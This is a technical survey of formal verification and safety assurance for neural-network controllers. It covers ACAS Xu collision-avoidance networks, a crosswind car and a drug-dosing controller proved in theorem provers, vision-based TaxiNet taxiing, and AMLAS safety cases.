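Even with perfect cameras, detectors and trackers, a controller can choose the wrong manoeuvre. Researchers have studied this problem closely in ACAS Xu, the aircraft benchmark, because its networks take a few measurements instead of an image. Verifiers have proved many properties of these networks, but they still steer simulated aircraft into collisions.

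### The ACAS Xu prototype

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system under development, and ACAS Xu is its variant for unmanned aircraft. Its designers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 GB. That is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers tried replacing the table with neural networks that need less than 3 MB. The networks were a research prototype, so their failures are not evidence about aircraft in service.

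Seven numbers describe an encounter between the controlled aircraft and an intruder: the distance $\rho$ between them, the angle $\theta$ at which the intruder appears, the intruder's relative heading $\psi$, the two speeds, the time $\tau$ until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers trained a separate network for each combination of nine values of $\tau$ and five previous advisories, which gives 45 networks. Each network takes the other five numbers as input and has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

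### What the early proofs cover

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced an SMT-based verifier of the same name and tested ten properties. Property 3 is the rule that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

| Property | Networks proved | Networks refuted | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
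| 2: same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 and 4: intruder directly ahead, approaching or slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10: one particular advisory in a given region | 1 each | 0 | 0 |
| 7: large vertical separation: no strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8: large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

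The researchers later judged the violations of property 2 acceptable, because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advisory. The counterexample to property 8 was a real disagreement with the lookup table, and they planned to correct the disagreement by retraining.

All ten are *open-loop* properties, meaning each concerns a single run of a network. Property 3 shows how little this can establish about collisions. It applies at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the controlled aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The gap closes by at least 1,940 feet every second, so the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other in less than 0.7 seconds. Even a strong turn moves the controlled aircraft sideways by only about 12 feet in that time. If the two aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass dangerously close whatever the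 network advises.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop of controller and aircraft. They counted a collision whenever the two aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, which aviation calls a near mid-air collision. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and a controlled aircraft that follows each advisory exactly and at once, all of which favour the system.

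1. **Round the state.** Divide positions into cells of 500 feet, speeds into cells of 100 feet per second and headings into cells of 1.5 degrees. The network receives the same rounded input for every state in a cell, so its advisory is the same throughout the cell. This is *state quantization*, and it leaves the numbers inside the network unchanged.
2. **Divide up the collisions.** Split the set of all collision states along the cell boundaries. With all speeds, headings, previous advisories and two kinds of vertical motion, this gives 1,267,200 pieces.
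3. **Go back one second.** For a fixed turn rate, the equations of motion are linear, so a matrix gives the exact set of states that lead to a piece one second later.
4. **Run the networks.** Keep only the cells in which a network would really have given the advisory assumed in step 3.
5. **Repeat.** If no earlier states remain for any piece, the rounded system is safe. If a path leads back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, or 10 nautical miles, where the system is not yet active, the rounded system can reach a collision.
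6. **Replay.** Simulate that path with the original networks and unrounded inputs. If there is no collision, halve one of the cell sizes and start again.

For example, suppose the aircraft are 400 feet apart on a head-on course, closing at 1,000 feet per second under "clear of conflict". One second earlier they were 1,400 feet apart. That distance falls in the cell from 1,000 to 1,500 feet, so the network receives the cell's midpoint, 1,250. If the network outputs "strong right", the aircraft could not have continued straight, and the search discards this path. If it outputs "clear of conflict", the search goes back another second, to 2,400 feet.

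The method works for a network of any size or type because it runs the network without analysing its layers. This also avoids the floating-point problems of ordinary verifiers, if the runs use the deployed program. However, the network must have few inputs, because each added input multiplies the number of cells. This rules out networks that take camera images.

### Collisions with the original networks

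On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred with the original networks. Bak and Tran describe four cases in detail.

| Case | Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | Distance at collision (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate turn | 140 | 1,113 | 309 |
| Tail chase | 114 | 1,100 | 254 |
| Fast own aircraft | 964.1 | 1,198 | 498.5 |
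| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | below 500 |

In the first case, the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft is too slow to get clear. Flying straight would also have brought the two aircraft within about 490 feet of each other, according to a calculation from the published starting state, so the system failed to prevent this collision but did not cause it.

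The tail chase, in which the intruder approaches from behind, is more worrying. The controlled aircraft has already cleared the intruder's path, but at a distance of 54,540 feet the system orders a weak right turn, and 54 seconds later the aircraft are 254 feet apart. By the same calculation, flying straight would keep them at least about 4,300 feet apart.

Bak and Tran then looked for conditions in which the system is safe. Using smaller cells of 250 feet and 50 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft's own speed is 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It failed at speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, where even smaller cells led to the counterexample at 964.1 feet per second. In that counterexample, the aircraft start at different altitudes and the final distance is only 1.5 feet inside the 500-foot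 limit.

The proof covers speeds of about 1,100 to 1,320 km/h, around the speed of sound, so it is of little use for a slow drone. It also applies to the rounded system, not the original one. Engineers could make it apply to the deployed software by adding the rounding there. Bak and Tran note that the result would behave like a large lookup table, and they expect it to perform slightly worse than the original networks.

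The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,200 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in 0.45 seconds, so they can pass through it between checks. The proof covers an almost identical encounter that starts a fraction of a second earlier, but in that encounter the networks receive slightly different inputs and may give different advice. Bak and Tran note that the method could cover continuous time by enlarging the analysed sets.

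### When an angle jumps from −π to π

The case with the slow intruder lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory changes from "weak left" to "strong right". At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and the angle $\theta$ changes from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. These two values describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. For example, the directions −179 degrees and 179 degrees are only 2 degrees apart, but the corresponding network inputs differ by 358 degrees.

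Bak and Tran call this jump the likely cause of the collision, but they did not test that explanation. One test would be to retrain the networks on the sine and cosine of the angle instead of the angle itself. Both change smoothly as the intruder passes behind, so this would remove the jump.

Local robustness proofs can miss faults that occur where an angle wraps from 179 to −179 degrees. A small norm ball around −179 degrees contains −178 degrees but not 179, so the network can be robust on both sides of the wraparound and still give opposite advice for almost identical encounters.

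### Random simulations

Researchers had earlier tested the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about one in 10,000. Sensor noise could have caused some of those near collisions. To find out how well random testing works without noise, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for each kind of vertical motion, under their own assumptions.

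| | Same altitude | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest own speed in a collision, random simulation | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Highest own speed in a collision, backward search | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

When altitude changes, a random simulation also has to start with the right $\tau$, and only about one in 21 million ended in a collision. A single batch would therefore find no collisions about 93% of the time. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, the slowest intruder in a collision flew at 927.6 feet per second in the random simulations and 390.1 in the backward search.

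The simulations drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole permitted range, not from real traffic, so these counts are not accident rates. The tail chase illustrates a different weakness in the usual risk score, which compares the number of near collisions with and without the system. A system that prevents many and causes a few can still score well.

### Forward reachability and its limits

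Most tools for analysing closed loops work forwards. They start with a set of possible states, bound the network's outputs over that set, and use the equations of motion to bound the states one step later. Each bound is slightly too wide, and the next step starts from the widened set. If each step overestimates the set's width by 3%, the set is 5.6 times its true width after 58 steps and about 110 times after 159. It can therefore overlap the collision states even when no real collision is possible.

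The annual ARCH-COMP competition has a category for systems with neural controllers, in which tools such as CORA, JuliaReach and NNV compete. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues write in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) that the guarantees of such tools usually cover only a fixed period, rarely more than a few hundred steps. That would be long enough for the encounters above, which last between 58 and 159 steps. For ACAS Xu, the main difficulties are the huge set of starting states and the switching between networks. According to Bak and Tran, earlier forward analyses of ACAS Xu covered only specific scenarios with small sets of starting states.

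A forward analysis proved the safety of Horizontal CAS, a simpler system with fewer and smaller networks. The proof assumed fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second and took 227 processor-hours. Bak and Tran's backward search proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe at the same speeds in 60.6 seconds, or at most about 2 processor-hours on their server. But the forward method can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and a pilot's delay, which the backward search leaves out.

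### Starting from the requirement

Engineers can also start with the requirement for the whole system and work out what the network must do to meet it. A solver then proves that the network does this, and engineers use an *interactive theorem prover*, a program that checks a human-guided proof step by step, to prove that the whole system therefore meets its requirement. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Vehicle* with a car in a crosswind.

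The car must stay on a straight road that extends 3 metres to either side of the centre. Let $p_k$ be its sideways position at step $k$, $v_k$ its sideways velocity and $w_k$ the wind. The sensor reads $s_k=p_k+r_k$, with an error $r_k$ of at most 0.25. The controller receives the current and previous readings and changes the velocity by $c_k$:

$$v_k=v_{k-1}+c_k,\qquad p_{k+1}=p_k+v_k+w_{k+1}.$$

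If the wind changes by $d$, which is at most 1 in either direction, substituting the previous step into this one gives

$$p_{k+1}=2p_k-p_{k-1}+c_k+d.$$

A controller that knew the exact positions could choose $c_k=-2p_k+p_{k-1}$ and leave only the wind's change. It has to use the sensor readings instead, and a trained network will also miss this target by some amount $e$. With $c_k=-2s_k+s_{k-1}+e$, the next position is

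$$p_{k+1}=d+e-2r_k+r_{k-1}.$$

The wind contributes at most 1 metre and the sensor errors at most 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The car therefore stays within 3 metres of the centre if $e$ is always less than 1.25 in either direction. This gives the property that the network must satisfy:

$$|c_k+2s_k-s_{k-1}|<1.25\quad\text{whenever } |s_k|\le 3.25 \text{ and } |s_{k-1}|\le 3.25.$$

The limit of 3.25 is enough because a car within 3 metres of the centre can't produce a larger reading. If the car is on the road now, it will be on the road at the next step, and the same argument then applies again, so the result holds for any number of steps. A forward analysis would stop after a fixed number. Daggitt and colleagues proved this result in the theorem prover Agda for every controller with the property, and used the solver Marabou to check that their three-layer network has it.

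The equivalent for ACAS Xu would be a set of encounters that includes every permitted start and no collisions. An aircraft that followed the advisories would never leave this set. Bak and Tran's counterexamples rule out such a set for the prototype's networks over the full range of speeds. To obtain one, engineers would have to change the networks or restrict the conditions of use.

### From metres to network inputs

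The property of the car's network is in metres, but the network's inputs run from 0 to 1. The software converts a reading $s$ into $z=(s+4)/8$, so the range from −3.25 to 3.25 metres becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625. In these units, with $z_0$ for the current reading and $z_1$ for the previous one, the requirement on the output $c$ is

$$2.75<c+16z_0-8z_1<5.25.$$

Few people would recognise this as a rule for staying on a road. If an engineer divided by 8 but forgot to add 4, the solver would check inputs from −0.40625 to 0.40625, which correspond to positions from −7.25 to −0.75 metres. Most of that range is off the road, and it leaves out the centre of the road and everything on the other side of it. Daggitt and colleagues use the term *embedding gap* for the lack of a practical way to connect the two kinds of statement. Their tool, Vehicle, lets engineers write the property in metres and generates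 both the solver's version and the theorem prover's version from it. It also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the proof stops working if someone retrains the network.

Discrete inputs cause another difficulty. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes/no input encoded as 0 or 1. Verifiers usually treat it as any number between 0 and 1, because checking the cases separately takes more computation. They can then report a counterexample at 0.97, a value the input never takes. ACAS Xu's designers avoided this problem for the previous advisory by training a separate network for each possible advisory.

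Vehicle handles only properties that Marabou can express, which have to be linear, and it assumes that networks compute with real numbers. Agda has to accept the solver's result without checking it. Daggitt and colleagues call the car a toy scenario, and they don't consider the method easy to apply to computer vision, which lacks precise specifications.

### A controller for drug doses

In the 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues extend Vehicle from Agda to three more theorem provers (Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra) and repeat the proof about the car in each. They also use Rocq to verify a system that changes continuously, a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin and must never let the drug's concentration exceed a safe limit. A network with two hidden layers chooses each dose from the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

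After a dose, its contribution to the concentration rises to a peak and then falls. If doses are far enough apart, all earlier contributions are already falling when the next dose arrives. The network therefore only has to satisfy

$$\text{current concentration}+\text{peak of the new dose}\le\text{safe limit}.$$

If the limit is 10 and the current concentration is 7, the new dose may add at most 3 at its peak. The concentration then stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same rule applies. Marabou verified that the trained network follows the rule, and about 1,200 lines of Rocq prove that the rule keeps the concentration safe at every future moment.

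The theorem assumes that the time between doses is never shorter than the time a dose takes to peak. It also treats the body as a single pool of blood, which the drug enters and leaves at known rates. The Rocq proof takes the network's property as an axiom, as the Agda proof did for the car. That property was verified only for patients aged 18 to 89. The safety property doesn't require the treatment to work, so a network that never gives a dose would satisfy it.

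## How can a guarantee be extended to a vehicle steered by camera images?

The proofs about ACAS Xu and the car in a crosswind all use a formula for the network's next input. From the positions and speeds of two aircraft, one can calculate the distance and angle that the network will receive a second later. Nobody has a formula for the image that a camera will record from a given position. The image also depends on the sun, the clouds, the state of the paint and the dirt on the lens, so the camera could record countless different images from the same position. Specifications built around one photograph don't help much, because a moving vehicle's camera soon records images outside the small region they cover.

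Many attempts use TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway. From each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A simple controller turns these estimates into steering commands. One version of the network has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. On 11,108 test images, its estimates were off by 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees on average. Researchers have analysed several versions against different safety limits, so the results below cannot be used to rank the methods.

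### Searching for failures in a simulator

The most direct method is to run the whole loop in a simulator and look for conditions in which it fails. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues did this in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). They used VerifAI, a toolkit that chooses test conditions, runs the tests and records how close each one came to violating the requirement. The flight simulator X-Plane rendered the camera images and simulated the aircraft's movement. Each test had six parameters: two for the starting position and one each for heading, cloud type, rain and time of day. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline. It had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in 10 seconds and stay there until the 30-second run ended.

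The original network met this requirement in 55% of about 4,000 random runs, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. When the researchers repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, every run succeeded, so the network's errors had caused the failures. Plots of the results against the six parameters showed that the network did badly in the early morning and where another runway crossed this one and interrupted its markings. It also failed erratically on clear afternoons. The researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon, and the erratic failures disappeared when they switched off shadows in the simulator.

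They then retrained the network on new images from the same range of conditions.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Even the best version usually strayed several metres from the centreline at the crossing. The network that succeeded in 82% of runs did worse after further training with extra pictures of the crossing, succeeding in only 73%. Fremont and colleagues consider a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, but note that TaxiNet is a prototype that Boeing doesn't intend to deploy.

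VerifAI searches for failures in simulation. Any failure it finds is a real failure of the simulated system, but finding none does not prove that none exist. If all 4,000 random runs had succeeded, they would have shown with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 0.075% for conditions drawn in the same way. The tests covered one runway between 6 am and 6 pm, so this claim would not extend to other runways or to night. Errors that last for many frames cause less difficulty here than in the methods below, because each run simulates 30 seconds of consecutive images. A shadow that would mislead the network for several seconds on a real runway can do the same in the simulator.

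### A generative network in place of the camera

To get a proof instead of a search, one can replace the camera with a generative model, like those suggested earlier for rain and dusk. Here the *generator* $G$ takes the vehicle's state $s$ and a few extra numbers $z$, called latents, and returns an image. The latents account for differences between images taken from the same position. With $f$ for the perception network, $K$ for the controller and $W$ for the vehicle's motion, one step of the loop becomes

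$$s_{t+1}=W\big(s_t,\;K(f(G(s_t,z_t)))\big),\qquad z_t\in Z.$$

Every part of this expression is now a known function, so the forward and backward methods for low-dimensional controllers apply.

Katz and colleagues used this approach for TaxiNet in 2022. Their generator was a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), which is trained to produce images that a second network will classify as real. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that Katz and colleagues shrank the X-Plane images to 8 × 16 grey pixels and compressed the GAN into a smaller network to make the analysis feasible. The GAN has two latents, each between −0.8 and 0.8. As with the rain generators, this range doesn't correspond to any known weather or lighting.

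Akinwande and colleagues replace the GAN with a *stochastic world model*, a generator whose latents are physical quantities. The state determines the layout of the image, and the latents rescale and shift its brightness or colours. For a car with automatic emergency braking, their colour model has one latent, the sun's height, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees.

They ran their verification procedure only on this braking system. The car must use 32 × 32-pixel images from the CARLA driving simulator to stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The starting states, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, form a grid of 10,000 cells. Cai and colleagues had analysed the greyscale version of this benchmark in 2025 with a generative adversarial network (GAN).

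| Image model | Analysis | Proved safe | Collision found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| The same GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

No controller could have prevented most of the collisions, so they are weak evidence about the network. The car can decelerate at no more than 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. By the same calculation, about 32% of the starting states end in a collision whatever the controller does, close to the 35% in which the analysis found one. Nearly all the undecided cells in the last row are ones the researchers had not yet analysed. The complete grey analysis took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. Working backwards from the obstacle settled more cells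 than any other step.

These proofs are about a car that sees generated images. To check the generators, Akinwande and colleagues compared their output with simulator frames held out of the world models' training. For taxiing, the best world model had a root-mean-square error of 8 grey levels, and the GANs about 10. For colour braking images, the world model's error was 30 levels and the GAN's was 49. The braking comparison somewhat favours the world model, because the researchers gave it the true height of the sun for each frame but set the GAN's latents to the middle of their range.

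The proof is also far from covering the simulator's own images, let alone those of a real camera, because a norm ball that covered an error of 30 levels would need a radius of at least 30 levels. The researchers acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the world model to the camera. They also don't claim that their bounds account for rounding errors in the software library that computes them. For the colour results, they replaced the benchmark's original perception network with one that is easier to verify.

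Persistent errors don't invalidate such a proof, provided the generator can produce the images that cause them. The analysis allows any latent values at every step, including the same values throughout, so it covers a low sun that misleads the network for ten seconds. But a generator trained on images without the aircraft's shadow may be unable to produce one, and then the proof doesn't cover any frame in which the shadow appears.

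### A table of errors in place of the camera and network

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replace both the camera and the network with a table, so they do not have to model images. The table records how often each true value leads to each estimate when TaxiNet runs on test images whose true positions are known. Of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft was heading roughly straight, for example, the network classified 67.5% correctly, 30.4% as turned left and 2.1% as turned right. The size of the table does not depend on the size of the network.

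A taxiway with only three positions shows how the calculation works. Suppose the controller moves the aircraft one position right if the network reports "left", one position left if it reports "right", and straight ahead if it reports "centre". The error rates below are invented.

| True position | Reports "left" | Reports "centre" | Reports "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Centre | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
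| Right | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

From the left position, a report of "right" sends the aircraft off the taxiway. From the centre, a wrong report only moves it to one side. Let $c_t$ be the probability that the aircraft is in the centre after $t$ steps, $e_t$ the probability that it is in the left or right position, and $o_t$ the probability that it has left the taxiway. Then

$$c_{t+1}=0.8c_t+0.7e_t,\qquad e_{t+1}=0.2c_t+0.2e_t,\qquad o_{t+1}=o_t+0.1e_t.$$

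| Step | Centre | Left or right | Off the taxiway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.764 | 0.196 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.748 | 0.192 | 0.060 |

After 20 steps, the probability that the aircraft has left the taxiway is about 32%. This kind of model, in which the next state depends only on the current state and chance, is called a *Markov chain*. Păsăreanu and colleagues built one for TaxiNet with five positions and three headings, and used the program PRISM to calculate the probability of moving more than 8 metres from the centreline or turning more than 35 degrees away from it. The calculation for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

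The arithmetic is exact, but its inputs are estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also calculated confidence intervals for the final probability, at levels from 95% to 99%. This was much slower, and they could not get beyond four steps within two hours. None of the 2,101 test images of an aircraft heading left led to an estimate of "heading right", so the model assigns this error zero probability, and the confidence intervals leave it out too. This error is dangerous because the controller may respond by turning further left. With 95% confidence, the data show only that it happens in fewer than about 0.14% of such images.

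#### Errors that persist

The calculation also treats the error at each step as independent of the last one. In the three-position example, suppose instead that a shadow makes the network report "right" throughout 10% of runs and "left" throughout another 10%. In the remaining runs, it always recognises the centre, and from either side it reports the correct position three times out of four and "centre" otherwise. If engineers take their test images evenly from all these runs, they measure the same table as before. But the aircraft leaves the taxiway within two steps in 20% of runs, ten times the calculated 2%. In the other runs it never leaves, so after 20 steps the risk is still 20%, below the calculated 32%. Engineers therefore can't tell from the table alone whether the calculated risk is too low or too high.

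Lighting is a common cause of such persistent errors, since a dark taxiway usually stays dark for the whole journey. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the network's errors separately on bright and dark TaxiNet images. The network classified the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They then calculated the risk that an aircraft would leave the safe range over two periods of 20 steps each, given at least a 90% probability that it started in the centre and heading straight.

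| Light in the two periods | Highest probability of an error |
|---|---|
| bright, bright | 3.0% |
| bright, dark | 32.3% |
| dark, bright | 36.8% |
| dark, dark | 55.1% |
| redrawn at every step | 30.7% |

The last row uses a single table for all the images. The resulting risk is ten times the value for a bright taxiway and little more than half the value for a dark one. An operator who relied on this figure might allow taxiing in the dark without knowing how much worse the system performs there.

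Engineers may not know in advance when the light will change. Watson and colleagues therefore prove a rule for any order of bright and dark periods. Suppose that, from every starting distribution that meets some condition, one period of either kind causes an error with probability at most $\epsilon$. Suppose also that the distribution of the aircraft that remain safe meets the same condition at the end. Then the probability of an error over $k$ periods is at most

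$$1-(1-\epsilon)^k .$$

A suitable condition for TaxiNet has $\epsilon=0.306$. The resulting bound is 52% for two periods and 84% for five, which is valid but of little practical use. In bright light alone, with a stricter starting condition, $\epsilon$ can be 0.01, which lowers the five-period bound to 5%.

The researchers warn that their models are simplified and that these probabilities should not be taken at face value. Separating bright periods from dark ones also removes only one cause of persistent errors. Within each period, the model still samples a new error at every step, so the analysis does not cover a shadow that misleads the network for half of a bright period.

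### What must the network get right?

All the methods so far start with the network's behaviour. One can instead work out which estimates would keep the aircraft safe, without considering any particular network. On the three-position taxiway, the only mistakes that take the aircraft off the taxiway are reporting "right" from the left position and "left" from the right position. If the network never confuses the two sides, the aircraft stays on the taxiway for any number of steps, no matter how often the network makes other mistakes. This condition is the *weakest assumption* on perception, meaning that a network keeps the system safe if and only if it meets the condition. Even a network that always reports "centre" meets it, because this toy taxiway has no wind or bends.

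Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, automate this reasoning for TaxiNet:

1. Check that the controller and aircraft are safe when every estimate is correct.
2. Allow the estimates to take any value, and find every sequence that ends in an unsafe state.
3. Work backwards, marking each state from which no choice of estimates can still prevent the error.
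4. Remove the sequences that lead to marked states. The remaining ones form the assumption.

The result can allow some estimates that an accuracy test would count as wrong. Suppose the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the centreline and has turned more than 11.66 degrees to the right. The network sorts position into three groups and heading into three, so it can give nine different estimates. Three of them are acceptable because they make the controller turn left, which is the only safe command. If errors in position and heading are independent, the error rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues publish for TaxiNet imply that the network gives the correct estimate in about 31% of such images and an acceptable one in about 74%.

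The method scales well with the number of possible estimates. With 101 position groups, the model of the controller and aircraft has 92,709 states, but an assumption that refers only to the network's estimates has 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute. Engineers can also use this form of the assumption as a run-time monitor.

The derivation is a proof within a model that divides the taxiway into bands and assumes that the aircraft follows each command exactly. It uses no images, so unrepresentative test data cannot invalidate it, and it holds for persistent errors as well as independent ones because the derived assumption restricts every estimate. Engineers still have to show that the camera and network together meet that assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof of this infeasible, so engineers have to test it on images, which brings back the problem of choosing representative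 ones. TaxiNet fails the test in the example above for about a quarter of images. Once a network violates the assumption, the proof doesn't guarantee safety or indicate how likely an accident is.

### Contracts and error models learned from data

A *perception contract* also states which estimates are acceptable in each state, but engineers can use measured errors to choose a contract that a real network is likely to meet. They then prove that the vehicle is safe whenever the contract holds, and test how often the network meets it. Hsieh and colleagues developed a method of this kind in 2022. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, it uses both the safety requirement and training data to find a suitable description of the network, and measures how close the real network comes to it. That measurement is statistical and doesn't give a probability that the whole system is safe.

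The car in a crosswind shows how difficult the testing is. The proof that it stays on the road assumes a sensor error of at most 0.25 metres. If a camera and network replaced the sensor, this limit would be their contract. If engineers checked 11,108 independent images, as many as in the TaxiNet test set, and found no error above the limit, they could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.027% of images from the same source violate the contract. A camera that records 20 frames a second produces 72,000 in an hour, so up to 19 could still be violations. The car may recover from each one if they are spread out, but if they are consecutive, it drives for about a second without any guarantee.

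Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, learn a model of the errors instead of a single limit. They start with an ideal sensor model, based on geometry or a simulator, and train a second model to add the disturbances found in real data. For blur and changes in contrast, which vary smoothly, they use a generative network. Lidar beams that bounce off metal surfaces and never return cause sudden gaps, so a classifier predicts which beams will be lost, and the model sets those beams to the maximum range.

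In 2020, Ivanov and colleagues trained controllers for a tenth-scale race car in simulation and proved that they were safe there, but the real car crashed repeatedly. Covering the reflective surfaces around the track significantly reduced the number of crashes. This suggests that the proofs did not hold for the real car mainly because the sensor model left out beams lost to reflections.

With the learned error model and an added component that cleans up the lidar scans, Waite and colleagues proved that the car can safely drive through an environment with such reflections. They judge the error model by comparing the controller's commands for real and modelled scans. They don't compare the scans beam by beam, because a gap that appears one beam away from its true place may not affect the steering. The comparisons of commands could also provide a statistical limit on the controller's error,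 but the researchers leave using that limit in the proof to future work.

Such a limit would still hold only on average, like the conformal limits for object detectors, so the scans that exceed it could all come from one corner with a metal panel.

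## How does a safety case carry a network-level result to the system?

Every proof and measured limit described so far comes with conditions, such as a maximum sensor error, a fixed order of addition or test images that resemble the road. Engineers who want to use one of these results to justify putting a vehicle into service need a safety case, in which they state the result's conditions and give reasons to believe they hold.

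### Claims, evidence and context

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, such as "the car brakes in time for pedestrians on country roads in daylight". Engineers split it into smaller claims, and split those again, until they can support each one directly with evidence such as a test report or a proof. The *context* of a claim specifies which car, software version and roads it covers. An *assumption* is a statement that the argument relies on but does not support. Many engineers draw all this as a tree of boxes in a standard format called Goal Structuring Notation.

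The steps between claims are judgements, which makes a safety case weaker than a mathematical proof. If a detector finds the pedestrian in 990 of 1,000 test images, that result supports the claim that it will find pedestrians on the road but doesn't prove it. A formal proof about a network belongs near the bottom of the tree, and most of the argument above it depends on judgements of this kind.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a method for building the part of the tree that concerns a machine-learning component. AMLAS, from the University of York, has six stages, each of which ends with a template for part of the argument.

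| Stage | What the engineers do | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | pick out the system safety requirements that depend on the component | requirements allocated to the component |
| 2. Requirements | translate these into measurable requirements on the network | performance and robustness requirements |
| 3. Data | specify, collect and check the data | development, internal test and verification data |
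| 4. Learning | train networks and select one | the network, with a log of design decisions |
| 5. Verification | check the network independently of its developers | test results, proofs and a log of the methods |
| 6. Deployment | install the network and test the whole system | integration test results and a log of errors |

In stage 1 of AMLAS, engineers allocate some of the system's safety requirements to the component, and in stage 6 they test the assembled system against them. AMLAS doesn't cover where these requirements come from, so its argument depends on an earlier hazard analysis having got them right.

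At stage 2, engineers translate the system's requirements, in metres and seconds, into requirements for the network, in pixels and percentages. One example in the guidance limits the error in a feature's position to 5 pixels. On the 60-degree camera used in earlier examples, 5 pixels at a distance of 50 metres correspond to 15 centimetres sideways. But if the software estimates distance from the lower edge of the box around a pedestrian, with the camera 1.4 metres above a flat road, the same error changes an estimate of 50 metres to 45 or 56. Engineers therefore have to support a separate claim that the network's requirements are a valid version of the system's. They can ask experts to review the network's requirements, or simulate a system that meets them and examine how it behaves.

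Formal verification supplies evidence at stage 5, alone or together with testing. The verifier's result supports the claim that the network has a certain formal property. Engineers must also argue that this property expresses what the requirement means, and that the mathematical model is close enough to the trained network and its surroundings. Several problems from earlier sections, including summation order and norm balls that miss real images, fit naturally under the claim about the model (G5.8 in the template), which Hawkins and colleagues include but leave undeveloped. They also doubt the value of norm-ball certificates on their own, because a user who knows that a network tolerates pixel changes below 0.06 around one image learns little about how it will perform in rain.

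### Deployment in the 2021 guidance

At stage 6, engineers install the network on the vehicle's computer and connect it to the sensors and the other software. They keep an *erroneous behaviour log* of the errors they expect, based on the tests and proofs from earlier stages. The log covers wrong outputs from the network and wrong inputs to it. Wrong inputs can come from sensor noise, faults in other components or attackers.

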